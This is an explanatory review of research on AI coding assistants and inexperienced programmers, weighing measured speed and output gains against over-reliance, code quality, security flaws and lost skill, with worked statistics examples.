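# AI help for inexperienced programmers: measuring productivity gains against over-reliance and lost skill

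## What the question is and what has to be measured

AI coding tools use large language models to write, complete and explain code. They reached a wide public with Copilot. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, previewed it in 2021 and began selling it in 2022. Much of the early research tested whether such tools make programmers faster, and on average they seemed to. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found that developers with Copilot finished a set task 55.8% faster than developers without it.

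A student or junior developer has to produce working code and also learn to write it themselves. An AI tool can help with the first while taking away the practice needed for the second. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes two programmers, one who lets the AI tool replace practice and one who uses it alongside their own practice. Both can turn in the same AI-assisted output despite having gained different levels of skill, so a manager or teacher who sees only the output cannot tell them apart.

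### Where "asset or liability" comes from

One early answer was that these tools are an asset to experts and a liability to novices. The phrase goes back to *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer: Asset or Liability?* (Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2022; revised 2023). "Liability" here means something whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits, not legal responsibility for faulty code.

In one of two tests, they gave Copilot short descriptions of problems from a standard algorithms textbook: eight ways of sorting a list, some operations on trees and graphs, and a scheduling problem. They asked for each solution three times, took up to ten suggestions each time, and repeated this 30 days later. Copilot produced correct code at least once for 19 of the 21 descriptions, but not dependably. Every suggestion for bubble sort, one of the simplest sorting methods, was correct in the first round,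 and none was in the second. The paper gives an average of 51% correct for sorting in the first round and 35% in the second, but leaves out the methods for which Copilot got nothing right. Counting those as zero lowers the averages to 45% and 17%.

The other test compared Copilot's solutions to five assignments in a Python course with 4,225 old student submissions. Averaged over the assignments, 59% of the students' submissions passed all the course's tests. Copilot's top suggestion passed 52% of the time, and its top ten suggestions 35%. But Copilot's mistakes were easier to fix. An automatic repair program corrected 95% of Copilot's faulty solutions and 89% of the students', and needed less time per repair for Copilot's.

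Two of the failures are more relevant to novices than the averages are. One assignment was to list people with the older ones at the front, and 92% of Copilot's suggestions put the youngest first. When the researchers changed the wording to "descending order", the share of correct solutions rose from 14% to 79%, an easy fix for anyone who knew the technical term. Another assignment had to be solved without Python's built-in sorting functions. All of the Copilot solutions counted as correct used them anyway. They were counted as correct because they passed the course's tests, so a student who ran those tests would not have seen the mistake.

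No novices or experts used Copilot in either test. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues compared Copilot's output with students' old homework. They knew nothing about the students' backgrounds and assumed the students were fair stand-ins for junior developers. They found that some of Copilot's suggestions were wrong, but they did not test whether experts would catch the wrong ones and novices would let them through. That is a sensible inference, and they worded it carefully, writing that novices "may fail" to filter out bad code. They also guessed that Copilot's suggestions might help novices improve, and they called for a study with human participants.

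### Three kinds of tool

The 2022 version of GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool. It suggested the next lines of code as the developer typed, and the developer accepted them or kept typing. A chat assistant answers questions and writes code on request, so a novice can ask it to explain an error message or just to fix the error. A coding agent carries out a whole task, editing files and running code with little supervision. Product names don't reliably show which of these a study tested, because GitHub now sells all three as Copilot.

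The kinds of AI help differ in how much the novice still has to do. A novice using autocomplete has the file open and must at least decide what comes next, while one using an agent can end up with a working program without having read any of it.

Most of the experiments on novices used autocomplete tools or chat assistants, with models much weaker than those of late 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the change with the time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks as about five hours in January 2026, and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that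 the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models have improved more slowly at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Three meanings of "novice"

A novice is someone with little experience of the work at hand, and that covers people in quite different positions.

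Students write code to build skill and mostly throw the code away once a teacher has marked it, so a tool that writes perfect homework may do them no good. A junior employee's code matters as well as their skill, because the code goes into software that people use, usually after a senior colleague has reviewed it. The employer pays partly for the code and partly in the hope of having a senior developer some years later.

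An experienced developer can also be a novice with an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment with Trio, a Python library, is about novices of this kind. They already know how to read an error message and when to distrust code that looks too simple, but they don't know the details of the library. This situation is common, and AI tools are probably making it more so. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they could not do before, and 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach.

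A result for one of these groups is at best a hint about the others. Students may lack the general habits that protect an experienced developer, while a junior employee has coworkers who notice mistakes. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues assumed that their results from students apply to junior developers, and a reader who sees only their conclusion can easily miss that assumption.

### Five outcomes

Speed and output are the easiest to measure. Speed is the time a task takes, and output is the amount of finished work, often counted in pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer submits for review). Quality means whether the code works, whether it resists attack and whether other developers can change it later.

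Measuring trust requires measuring both what people believe about the code and what is true of it, then comparing the two. Over-trust means believing AI output, or one's own AI-assisted work, to be better than it is. Understanding is whether people can explain the code they have just handed in, predict what it will do, or repair it. Researchers usually test this with a quiz. Later unaided skill is what people can do without AI after a period of work or study with it. For students, the worry is mostly about skill formation (gaining an ability in the first place), while for experienced developers it can also be about skill erosion (losing an ability through lack of practice).

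A novice can do well on some of these outcomes and badly on others in a single afternoon's work. They might finish early, hand in code that passes every test, and judge correctly that it works, but be unable to explain why it works. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues measured only the quality of the code the tool produced.

Over-reliance here covers two separate problems. One is accepting wrong AI output, which leads to bad code. The other is delegating work that programmers needed to do themselves in order to learn, which can happen even when the code is flawless. Better models should reduce the first problem, but they do not by themselves solve the second and may well make it worse, since programmers have less reason to step in when the tool is nearly always right.

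### Why practice can go well while learning goes badly

Psychologists have known for decades that how well people do during practice is a poor guide to what they can do later. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews the evidence. It defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and learning as the relatively lasting change in knowledge or behaviour that survives a break and carries over to new situations.

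In an experiment from 1968, people practised following a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them and some on their own. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

A likely reason is that the help prevented errors by replacing the effort that builds the skill. Recalling a fact or producing a movement makes it easier to do so again, even when the attempts are slow and often wrong. Memory experiments also suggest this. In one, people who read a passage twice remembered more of it after five minutes than people who read it once and then tried to recall it, but after two days and after a week, those who had tried to recall it remembered more. Similarly, an autocomplete suggestion tends to arrive just when a novice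 programmer would otherwise have to remember how to write a loop, so the code improves but the novice doesn't practice remembering.

People are unreliable judges of their own learning. Spreading study out is more effective than doing it all in one block, but in a survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students judged the single block more effective. So a novice's report that a tool is helping them learn is mainly evidence of how practice feels.

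Joystick tasks and prose passages are very different from programming, and help does not always hurt learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find that people perform better while using AI but that their unaided ability is unchanged or lower afterwards, though the outcome varies substantially with how the interaction is designed. A chat assistant that explains something a novice could not have worked out alone may well add to learning.

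### How to read the experiments

Comparing people who use a tool with people who do not is rarely enough to show what effect the tool had. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI help on request, then without help again. Those who asked for help did worse in the final round. The help may have reduced their practice, or they may have asked because they were already struggling. The second explanation is an example of a selection effect, a distortion that comes from differences between the people or tasks a study counts and those it leaves out or compares them with. Baseline scores from the first round partly address this problem, but they do not capture everything that leads a person to ask for help.

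A randomised trial gets round this by letting chance decide who, or which task, gets the tool. Suppose ten students spend a week on a new topic. A draw gives five of them a chat assistant, and the next day all ten sit an unaided test marked out of 20. These scores are invented:

| Row | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
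| 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Mean | 14 | 12 |

Whether a gap of two points is large depends on how much scores vary within each group, which the standard deviation measures. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from its group's mean and add up the squares, which gives 20 in each column. Dividing by one less than the number of students in the group gives 5, and the square root of 5 is 2.24. Cohen's d is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation: 2 / 2.24, or 0.89. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, so this effect counts as large.

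The estimate is also very uncertain, because with five students in a group, one unusual person can move the mean a lot. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that would include the true difference in 95% of many repeated trials. Here the interval for the reduction in scores with the assistant runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points, where a negative value means that scores improved. The data are therefore compatible with serious harm, no effect or a slight benefit. With fifty students in each group and the same means and spread, the interval would shrink to between 1.1 and 2.9 points, while d would stay at 0.89.

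Published intervals can also be very wide. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval was so wide partly because METR's test had few tasks long enough to allow a precise estimate.

Now read the table differently, as the scores of only five students, one to a row. Each studied two topics, one with the assistant and one without, and chance decided which topic got the assistant and which came first. This is a crossover design. Each student is compared with themselves, so it no longer matters much that the student in row 5 is stronger than the one in row 1. The losses, row by row, are 2, 1, 3, 0 and 4 points. They still average 2, but the confidence interval now runs from 0.04 to 3.96, just clear of zero, with half as many people. (Some papers calculate d for a crossover by dividing by the standard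 deviation of these differences, 1.58, which turns the same 0.89 into 1.26.)

A crossover works well for measuring speed on unrelated tasks, because finishing one has little effect on the next. It is harder to trust for measuring lasting skill, because whatever students learn about programming in the first week carries over into the second.

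## Measuring speed and output at each level of experience

Randomised trials of AI tools measure speed better than any other outcome, and their designs vary. Some researchers give every participant the same task. Others give a tool to part of a company's staff and count the finished work, or let developers bring their own tasks and randomly decide for each one whether they may use AI. The results range from tasks taking less than half as long to tasks taking a fifth longer. Differences in the participants and their tasks probably explain most of that range, but some of it arises only because the results are expressed in different units.

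### One task for everyone

Peng and colleagues based their figure of 55.8% on a single small program. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 professional programmers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The server only had to turn a text request into a text reply, without handling network traffic. Participants started from a skeleton of the program and could run its twelve tests at any time. The clock stopped when all twelve passed. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to use Copilot, while the other 50 worked as usual and could search the web. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it.

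The 95% interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, so the trial shows that Copilot helped on this task but gives only a very rough estimate of how much. Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey after it. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

This paper is also an early source for the idea that novices gain most. Its participants had six years of coding experience on average, so few were beginners, but each extra year went with about eight minutes less time saved. That estimate is shaky because it comes from only 70 people. If experience made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would still turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.063), slightly above the usual 5% cutoff. The evidence was statistically clearer that people who programmed for more hours a day gained more, as did those aged 25 to 44, but neither trait is typical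 of novices.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a trial inside a company in which developers with AI were about 21% faster on a made-up task. Those who spent more of the day coding seemed to gain more from AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Studies in other fields suggest more clearly that beginners gain the most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment on professional writing found large time savings, concentrated among the less skilled, and that a study of customer-support agents also found larger gains for novices. One plausible reason is that a chat assistant gives everyone a competent draft, which helps people more if they would have written a poor one. Novices may benefit less in programming. A weak writer can often tell that a letter reads well, but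 a novice programmer with a competent-looking function still has to fit it into the rest of the program and find out whether it works.

### Output across whole firms

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies designed and ran the trials, MIT Sloan reports, and shared the data afterwards. In 2022 and 2023, each company let a randomly chosen group of its developers use Copilot before the rest, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week. Using Copilot raised that number by 26%.

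The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 6% to 46%. The estimate is imprecise for such a large sample, partly because weekly pull requests are a noisy measure. Developers at Microsoft completed none in nearly two thirds of weeks. Uptake was also low at first. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered the tool signed up within two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails the following February. By April the developers without Copilot were asking for it, and Microsoft ended the trial early. The results also varied across the three companies, according to the abstract of the published version.

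Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels, so the evidence on experience comes from one company. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) puts the gains at 21–40% for junior developers and 7–16% for senior ones. Cui and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. They also found that less experienced developers were more likely to start using Copilot.

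### From being offered a tool to using it

The companies randomised only the offer of Copilot, but the 26% figure is for developers who used it. An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of offering it.

A firm offers a tool to 100 randomly chosen developers and not to another 100. Forty of those offered the tool use it, and 60 ignore it. After a month, the group with the offer has completed 1,080 tasks and the other group 1,000, so the offer added 80 tasks, or 0.8 per developer, a rise of 8%. If the offer made no difference to the 60 who ignored the tool, all 80 extra tasks came from the 40 users, an average of two each. In general, the effect of using the tool is the effect of the offer divided by the difference in take-up between the groups, here 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

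Comparing users with non-users directly would greatly overstate the tool's effect in this example. Suppose the 40 users completed 15 tasks each and the 60 non-users completed 8 each, for a total of 1,080. The users' output is almost twice that of the non-users, but by the calculation above, the tool accounts for only two of their 15 tasks. It raised their output by about 15%, from 13 tasks to 15. The rest of the gap exists because the more productive developers were the ones who tried the tool.

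If users pass on code or advice to colleagues who ignored the tool, some of the 80 extra tasks belong to the non-users, and dividing by the take-up rate gives too high an estimate for users. The estimate also applies only to people who take up a tool when someone offers it, who may differ from those who would have to be pushed. At 40% take-up, the division makes both the effect and its uncertainty interval two and a half times as large.

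A manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs to know the effect of offering the tool, while a junior developer deciding whether to use it needs to know the effect of using it. The gap between juniors and seniors can depend on which effect is measured. Suppose half of juniors use a tool and gain 30% in output, while three in ten seniors use it and gain 10%. Buying licences for everyone then raises average output by 15% among juniors and 3% among seniors, a fivefold difference, although the gain from use differs only threefold.

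A recent natural experiment estimated both the effect of having access to a model and the effect of using it, though it compared two AI models. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had been using it, most of whom fell back on the weaker Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of their pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. Developers used it for only about half of their pull requests when they had the choice, so the estimated effect on a pull request written with it was 2.7 points. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The measure had little room to rise, since about 93% of these developers' pull requests were already merged within a week before Fable 5 came out,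 and in a sample that Hua checked, 95% of pull requests were merged by the developers who wrote them.

### Developers' own tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both earlier designs. Writing a basic web server is unlike most software work, and the code probably resembles much of what the model saw in training. Pull request counts can rise without more work getting done, because developers with AI may split the same work into smaller pieces.

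In a trial at METR, sixteen developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI only after the developer had described it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, those with AI took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%).

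The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Participants in the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues erred in the opposite direction, guessing that the tool had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. Developers can overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps them, so their impressions are a poor substitute for measured times.

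Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be confident about subgroups like this, but familiarity is a sensible explanation, because a developer who already knows which file to change and why has little to gain from a model that has to work it out.

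Someone new to a project lacks that advantage. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large speed-ups in unfamiliar code or small new projects, though they did not test this. No one in the trial was a novice, so the 19% slowdown is not evidence that AI slows novices down.

Measuring output by volume can hide a slowdown. AI tools slowed developers down in this trial, but the developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the time they expected their tasks to take, when they could use AI. A researcher counting lines would have concluded that the tools raised output.

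### Putting the results on one scale

Some studies report time saved and others report extra output, and the percentages are not interchangeable. If a tool cuts the time per task by a fraction t, the number of tasks per hour becomes 1 / (1 − t) times what it was. A time saving of 55.8% therefore gives 1 / 0.442 = 2.26, or 126% more tasks per hour. A programmer who completes 26% more tasks in the same time spends 1 / 1.26 = 0.79 of the old time on each, a saving of 21%. If each task takes 19% longer, the programmer completes 1 / 1.19 = 0.84 times as many per hour, or 16% fewer.

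| Study | Reported result | Time per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, set task | 55.8% less time | −56% | +126% |
| Cui and colleagues, three firms | 26% more tasks | −21% | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues, own tasks | 19% more time | +19% | −16% |

The percentage of time saved and the percentage increase in output differ more as effects grow, because only the first is capped at 100%. In the Copilot trial, the estimate of 55.8% less time has a confidence interval of 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to completing 1.3 to 9 times as many tasks per hour.

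Published work often confuses time saved with output gained. Peng and colleagues report a "55.8% increase in productivity", but if productivity means output per hour, the increase they measured was more than twice that. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 26% gain found by Cui and colleagues as roughly half of Peng's figure. The gap is wider when both results are put on the same scale. Cui's gain in tasks per hour was about a fifth of Peng's, and the saving in time was a little over a third of Peng's.

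The results may still be more consistent than they seem. Peng and colleagues timed people who were only writing code, whereas a pull request at a company also involves deciding what to build, discussing it and answering a reviewer's comments. If coding makes up 37% of the time spent on each pull request, and Copilot cuts that part by 55.8% without changing the rest, total time falls by 21%. Output then rises by 26%, the increase Cui and colleagues found. The 37% is an assumption chosen to make the results match, but it seems plausible.

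Converting the firms' results to hours also assumes that developers worked as long as before and that their pull requests stayed the same size. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size fairly stable. That seems reasonable for autocomplete in 2022, but less so for agents, which can produce a whole pull request from one instruction.

### Why the repeat could not settle the question

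METR started a repeat of its trial in August 2025 with newer tools, when many developers were already using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they do not trust the result. The repeat covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Those ten took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These savings are equivalent to completing 22% and 4% more tasks per hour.

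Both intervals include zero. A larger trial would have narrowed them but would not have fixed the main problem, which was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do those tasks.

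Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two. Doing all ten with AI takes 80 hours instead of 100, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers find a saving of only 5%, or 76 hours instead of 80. The trial then understates the saving across all the developer's work, even though the coin tosses were fair.

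Agents also made time harder to record, because developers worked on other things while an agent ran. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true gain and that developers in early 2026 were faster with AI than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. The 19% slowdown is therefore not reliable evidence about current tools, and the repeat study does not give a reliable figure to replace it.

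METR considered several solutions, including shorter trials with better pay and giving each developer AI for everything or for nothing. The second option stops developers from picking their tasks but makes refusals more likely. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, reports a pilot that returned to a set task and let everyone use AI. It randomly assigned participants to either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing AI model further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

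With this design, participants are not tempted to hold tasks back, and the comparison is between the tools people actually choose between. It cannot show what either model adds to working without AI. It also covers only one specialised task, whose result is easy to score. Hua found no clear gain from newer models in everyday work. Developers who switched to one had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

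### What agents do to output

The first large studies of coding agents report more merged code. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, a 2025 study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that organisations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent was introduced. Experienced developers were more likely to plan before writing code. They also accepted the agent's code more often, with a 6% higher acceptance rate for each standard deviation of extra experience.

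Microsoft's rollout in early 2026 provides better evidence on who gains. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses records from tens of thousands of the company's engineers, who had access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run in a text terminal. The researchers estimated how many pull requests engineers who were using either tool in the second week of January would have merged without it, based on the records of engineers who never used either. Over the next four months, the users merged 24% more pull requests than estimated, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The same method applied to a date in October, before the rollout, gave a difference of −1%, close to the zero expected if the method works.

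The 24% gain and the 26% gain for autocomplete come from different comparisons. Cui and colleagues compared Copilot with no Copilot. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent mode in their code editors, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those. The engineers also chose whether to use the new tools, which makes this weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial.

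Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared weeks in which an engineer used the agents with weeks in which the same engineer did not, to see which engineers gained most. At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers merged 21% more pull requests. Engineers at more junior levels and senior managers gained more than that. Gains were also larger for engineers in their first year or with many years at the company than for those in between. The first-year gain may be overstated, because new hires get faster anyway as they settle in. The researchers therefore left out anyone with less than six months at Microsoft, but some of the rest may still have been settling in.

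Comparing weeks can also mislead, because a developer who spends a week in meetings will use an agent little and open few pull requests, whether or not the agent helps. Differences in workload could account for part of the steep rise in gains with use, from 15% at three days a week to 50% at five or more.

Engineers in the two most junior grades had 13–14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, whereas in Microsoft's earlier trial the less experienced took up autocomplete more readily. In the researchers' survey, one engineer doubted that juniors could use agents as effectively, because they "don't know what they don't know". The output figures do not support this doubt, at least for juniors who were already productive. The study counted only engineers who had merged at least two pull requests in the four weeks before the rollout, so it left out people still struggling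 to ship anything.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that AI tools increased developers' code output more than their software releases. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They measured commits (batches of changes recorded while working) and releases (versions packaged for users). Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. The total rise was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases rose by only 30%.

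The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% comes from autocomplete, which raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer, which raised them by another 20% (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). Without the agents that work on their own, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%, which is still a steep drop. The method may also overstate the effects on code. For autocomplete, randomised trials by Cui and colleagues found that commits rose by only 14%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

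Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with everyone else's and decide when it is ready, and in a company much of that falls to senior developers. Their estimate of how easily AI output can replace this human effort is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. A simple version of their model gives a feel for the number. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on getting it released, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

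output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25, but the equal weights are invented. Doubling the code while H stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, and code beyond that adds almost nothing. A team in this position gains more from adding a second good reviewer than from writing code faster.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they checked, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch.

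Agents also change which tasks people choose. For example, a developer may spend an hour using one to build an internal dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. That is a tenfold speed-up, but the gain in value is much smaller if the dashboard was never worth ten hours of work. METR therefore asked about value separately from speed in a survey published in May 2026. The 349 technical workers who responded gave a median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times for the change in the value of their work, though METR sees reasons to doubt this figure.

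### Do novices gain most?

Broadly, studies have found that autocomplete helped novices most, while agents help experts more. However, the studies define "experience" quite differently, and not all of them show a gain.

| Study | Kind of tool | Meaning of less experienced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | Fewer years of coding | Saved more time, p = 0.063 |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Lower grade or shorter service | Larger rise in pull requests |
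| Becker and colleagues | Chat and agent | Less familiar with the task | Smaller slowdown |
| Plushcap on Sarkar | Agent | Less experienced developer | Accepted less of the agent's code |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Agent | Lower grade or shorter service | Larger rise in pull requests, as for the most senior |
| Demirer and colleagues | All three | Less active on GitHub | Larger rise in commits |

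The evidence that autocomplete helps less experienced programmers more comes from one borderline result and one company's records. Both point the same way, so the claim is likely but not certain. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of AI coding tools, reaches a similar view. Juniors appear to benefit more in five of the studies it covers. Findings for seniors include smaller gains, no significant effect and a decline, but one study found that only experienced developers benefited.

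Sarkar's result, the main evidence that agents have reversed the pattern and now favour senior developers, measures acceptance of the agent's code, not output. Senior developers may accept more code because they write clearer instructions or can check it quickly, and juniors who reject more could still gain more in output. At Microsoft, where researchers did measure output under agents by grade, juniors gained more than mid-level engineers and, unexpectedly, so did senior managers. The evidence therefore does not show a reversal. It suggests that, as well as juniors, agents particularly help people who know what they want built but have had little time to build it.

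Percentages also make juniors' gains look larger because juniors start from a lower output. If a junior goes from two pull requests a week to three and a senior from six to seven and a half, the junior has gained 50% and the senior 25%, but the senior has added more work. Differences in how juniors and seniors spend their time can have a similar effect. Suppose a pull request takes a junior eight hours of coding and two of discussion, and takes a senior four hours of coding and six of design and discussion. A tool that cuts coding time by a quarter for both saves the junior two hours out of ten and the senior one. The junior's output rises by 25% and the senior's by 11%, although the tool speeds up coding equally for both.

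A manager can reasonably expect junior developers who already ship code to ship more of it with these tools, with a larger percentage gain than their mid-level colleagues. These trials don't provide a direct estimate for students or complete beginners, because all the participants could already do the work by hand.

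## Checking the code for errors, security flaws and upkeep

A pull request counts as one unit of output whether its code runs for ten years or fails the next day. The problems caused by bad code tend to appear late and fall on someone else. If a junior developer saves three hours with an AI tool and a senior colleague then spends four hours repairing the result, the team loses an hour, but the junior's measured output still rises. The large trials of output barely measured these problems. Borg, Hewett and colleagues point out in *Echoes of AI* (2025) that Cui and colleagues checked quality only by how often new code built successfully, meaning that the computer could turn it into a running program. That rate fell at Accenture but showed no difference when the three companies were combined.

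### How to measure bad code

Researchers check whether code is correct by running tests on it, preferably ones the programmer has not seen. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 students to write eleven functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. The students could run a set of basic tests as they worked. Afterwards the researchers ran 43 more, which covered awkward cases such as missing data or a list position of zero.

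Code that passes its tests can still be insecure, because an attacker will try things the tests don't cover. One second-year student handed in a function identical to one of the AI tool's suggestions. It passed the basic tests, but it copied an item's name into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the name's length. A long name would overwrite whatever was stored next to it, a kind of mistake that attackers often exploit.

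Sandoval and colleagues found that automatic scanners for security flaws raised too many false alarms and missed too many real flaws. Three of the researchers instead spent 66 person-hours reading every submission together, without knowing who had used AI. This workload is one reason security experiments tend to be small.

Upkeep is the later work of fixing and extending code. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that make this work harder. The most direct way to measure upkeep is to time other developers as they change the code. An automatic score such as CodeHealth takes less effort. It runs from 1 to 10 and drops when code contains patterns that are hard to follow, such as conditions nested inside other conditions. Researchers can also count rework, the further changes an author makes to a pull request after submitting it. They can do this for thousands of projects at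 once, but rework is ambiguous because a stricter reviewer leads to more of it for the same code.

### The early security experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five short tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make. Two thirds were undergraduates, and 62% had programmed for five years or less. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 to work without AI. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of each group whose answer was fully secure.

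| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in C | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, the assistant often wrote plausible but flawed code that checked whether a file's address began with the name of the permitted folder. Two dots in an address mean "go up one level", so an address can begin with that folder's name and still lead outside it. People who got this right either already knew about the problem or came across it while searching the web. Those with the assistant may have searched less.

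The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only 14 people worked without AI, so each accounts for seven percentage points of that group's results. Perry and colleagues adjusted for programming experience, student status and security training, then corrected for running several tests, and found no statistically significant effect of AI on any single task. Across all five tasks, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a p-value of 0.056.

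On every task, people with AI also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without it.

On some tasks, participants without security experience copied more of the assistant's output directly. They copied 25% of it on the database task, compared with 7% for those with security experience, but the shares were about equal on the signing task. Participants with more years of programming experience tended to write more secure code, though this association fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The published analysis doesn't test whether AI harmed less experienced people's code more.

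In the shopping-list experiment, Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They gave 58 students two weeks to finish, and half had an autocomplete tool that used a small version of Codex. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 10% more severe flaws per line with AI. Among functions that compiled (that the computer could translate into a program), the data ruled out a larger increase (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the basic tests, the average rate of severe flaws was 22% lower with AI, but the test for ruling out an increase above 10% narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

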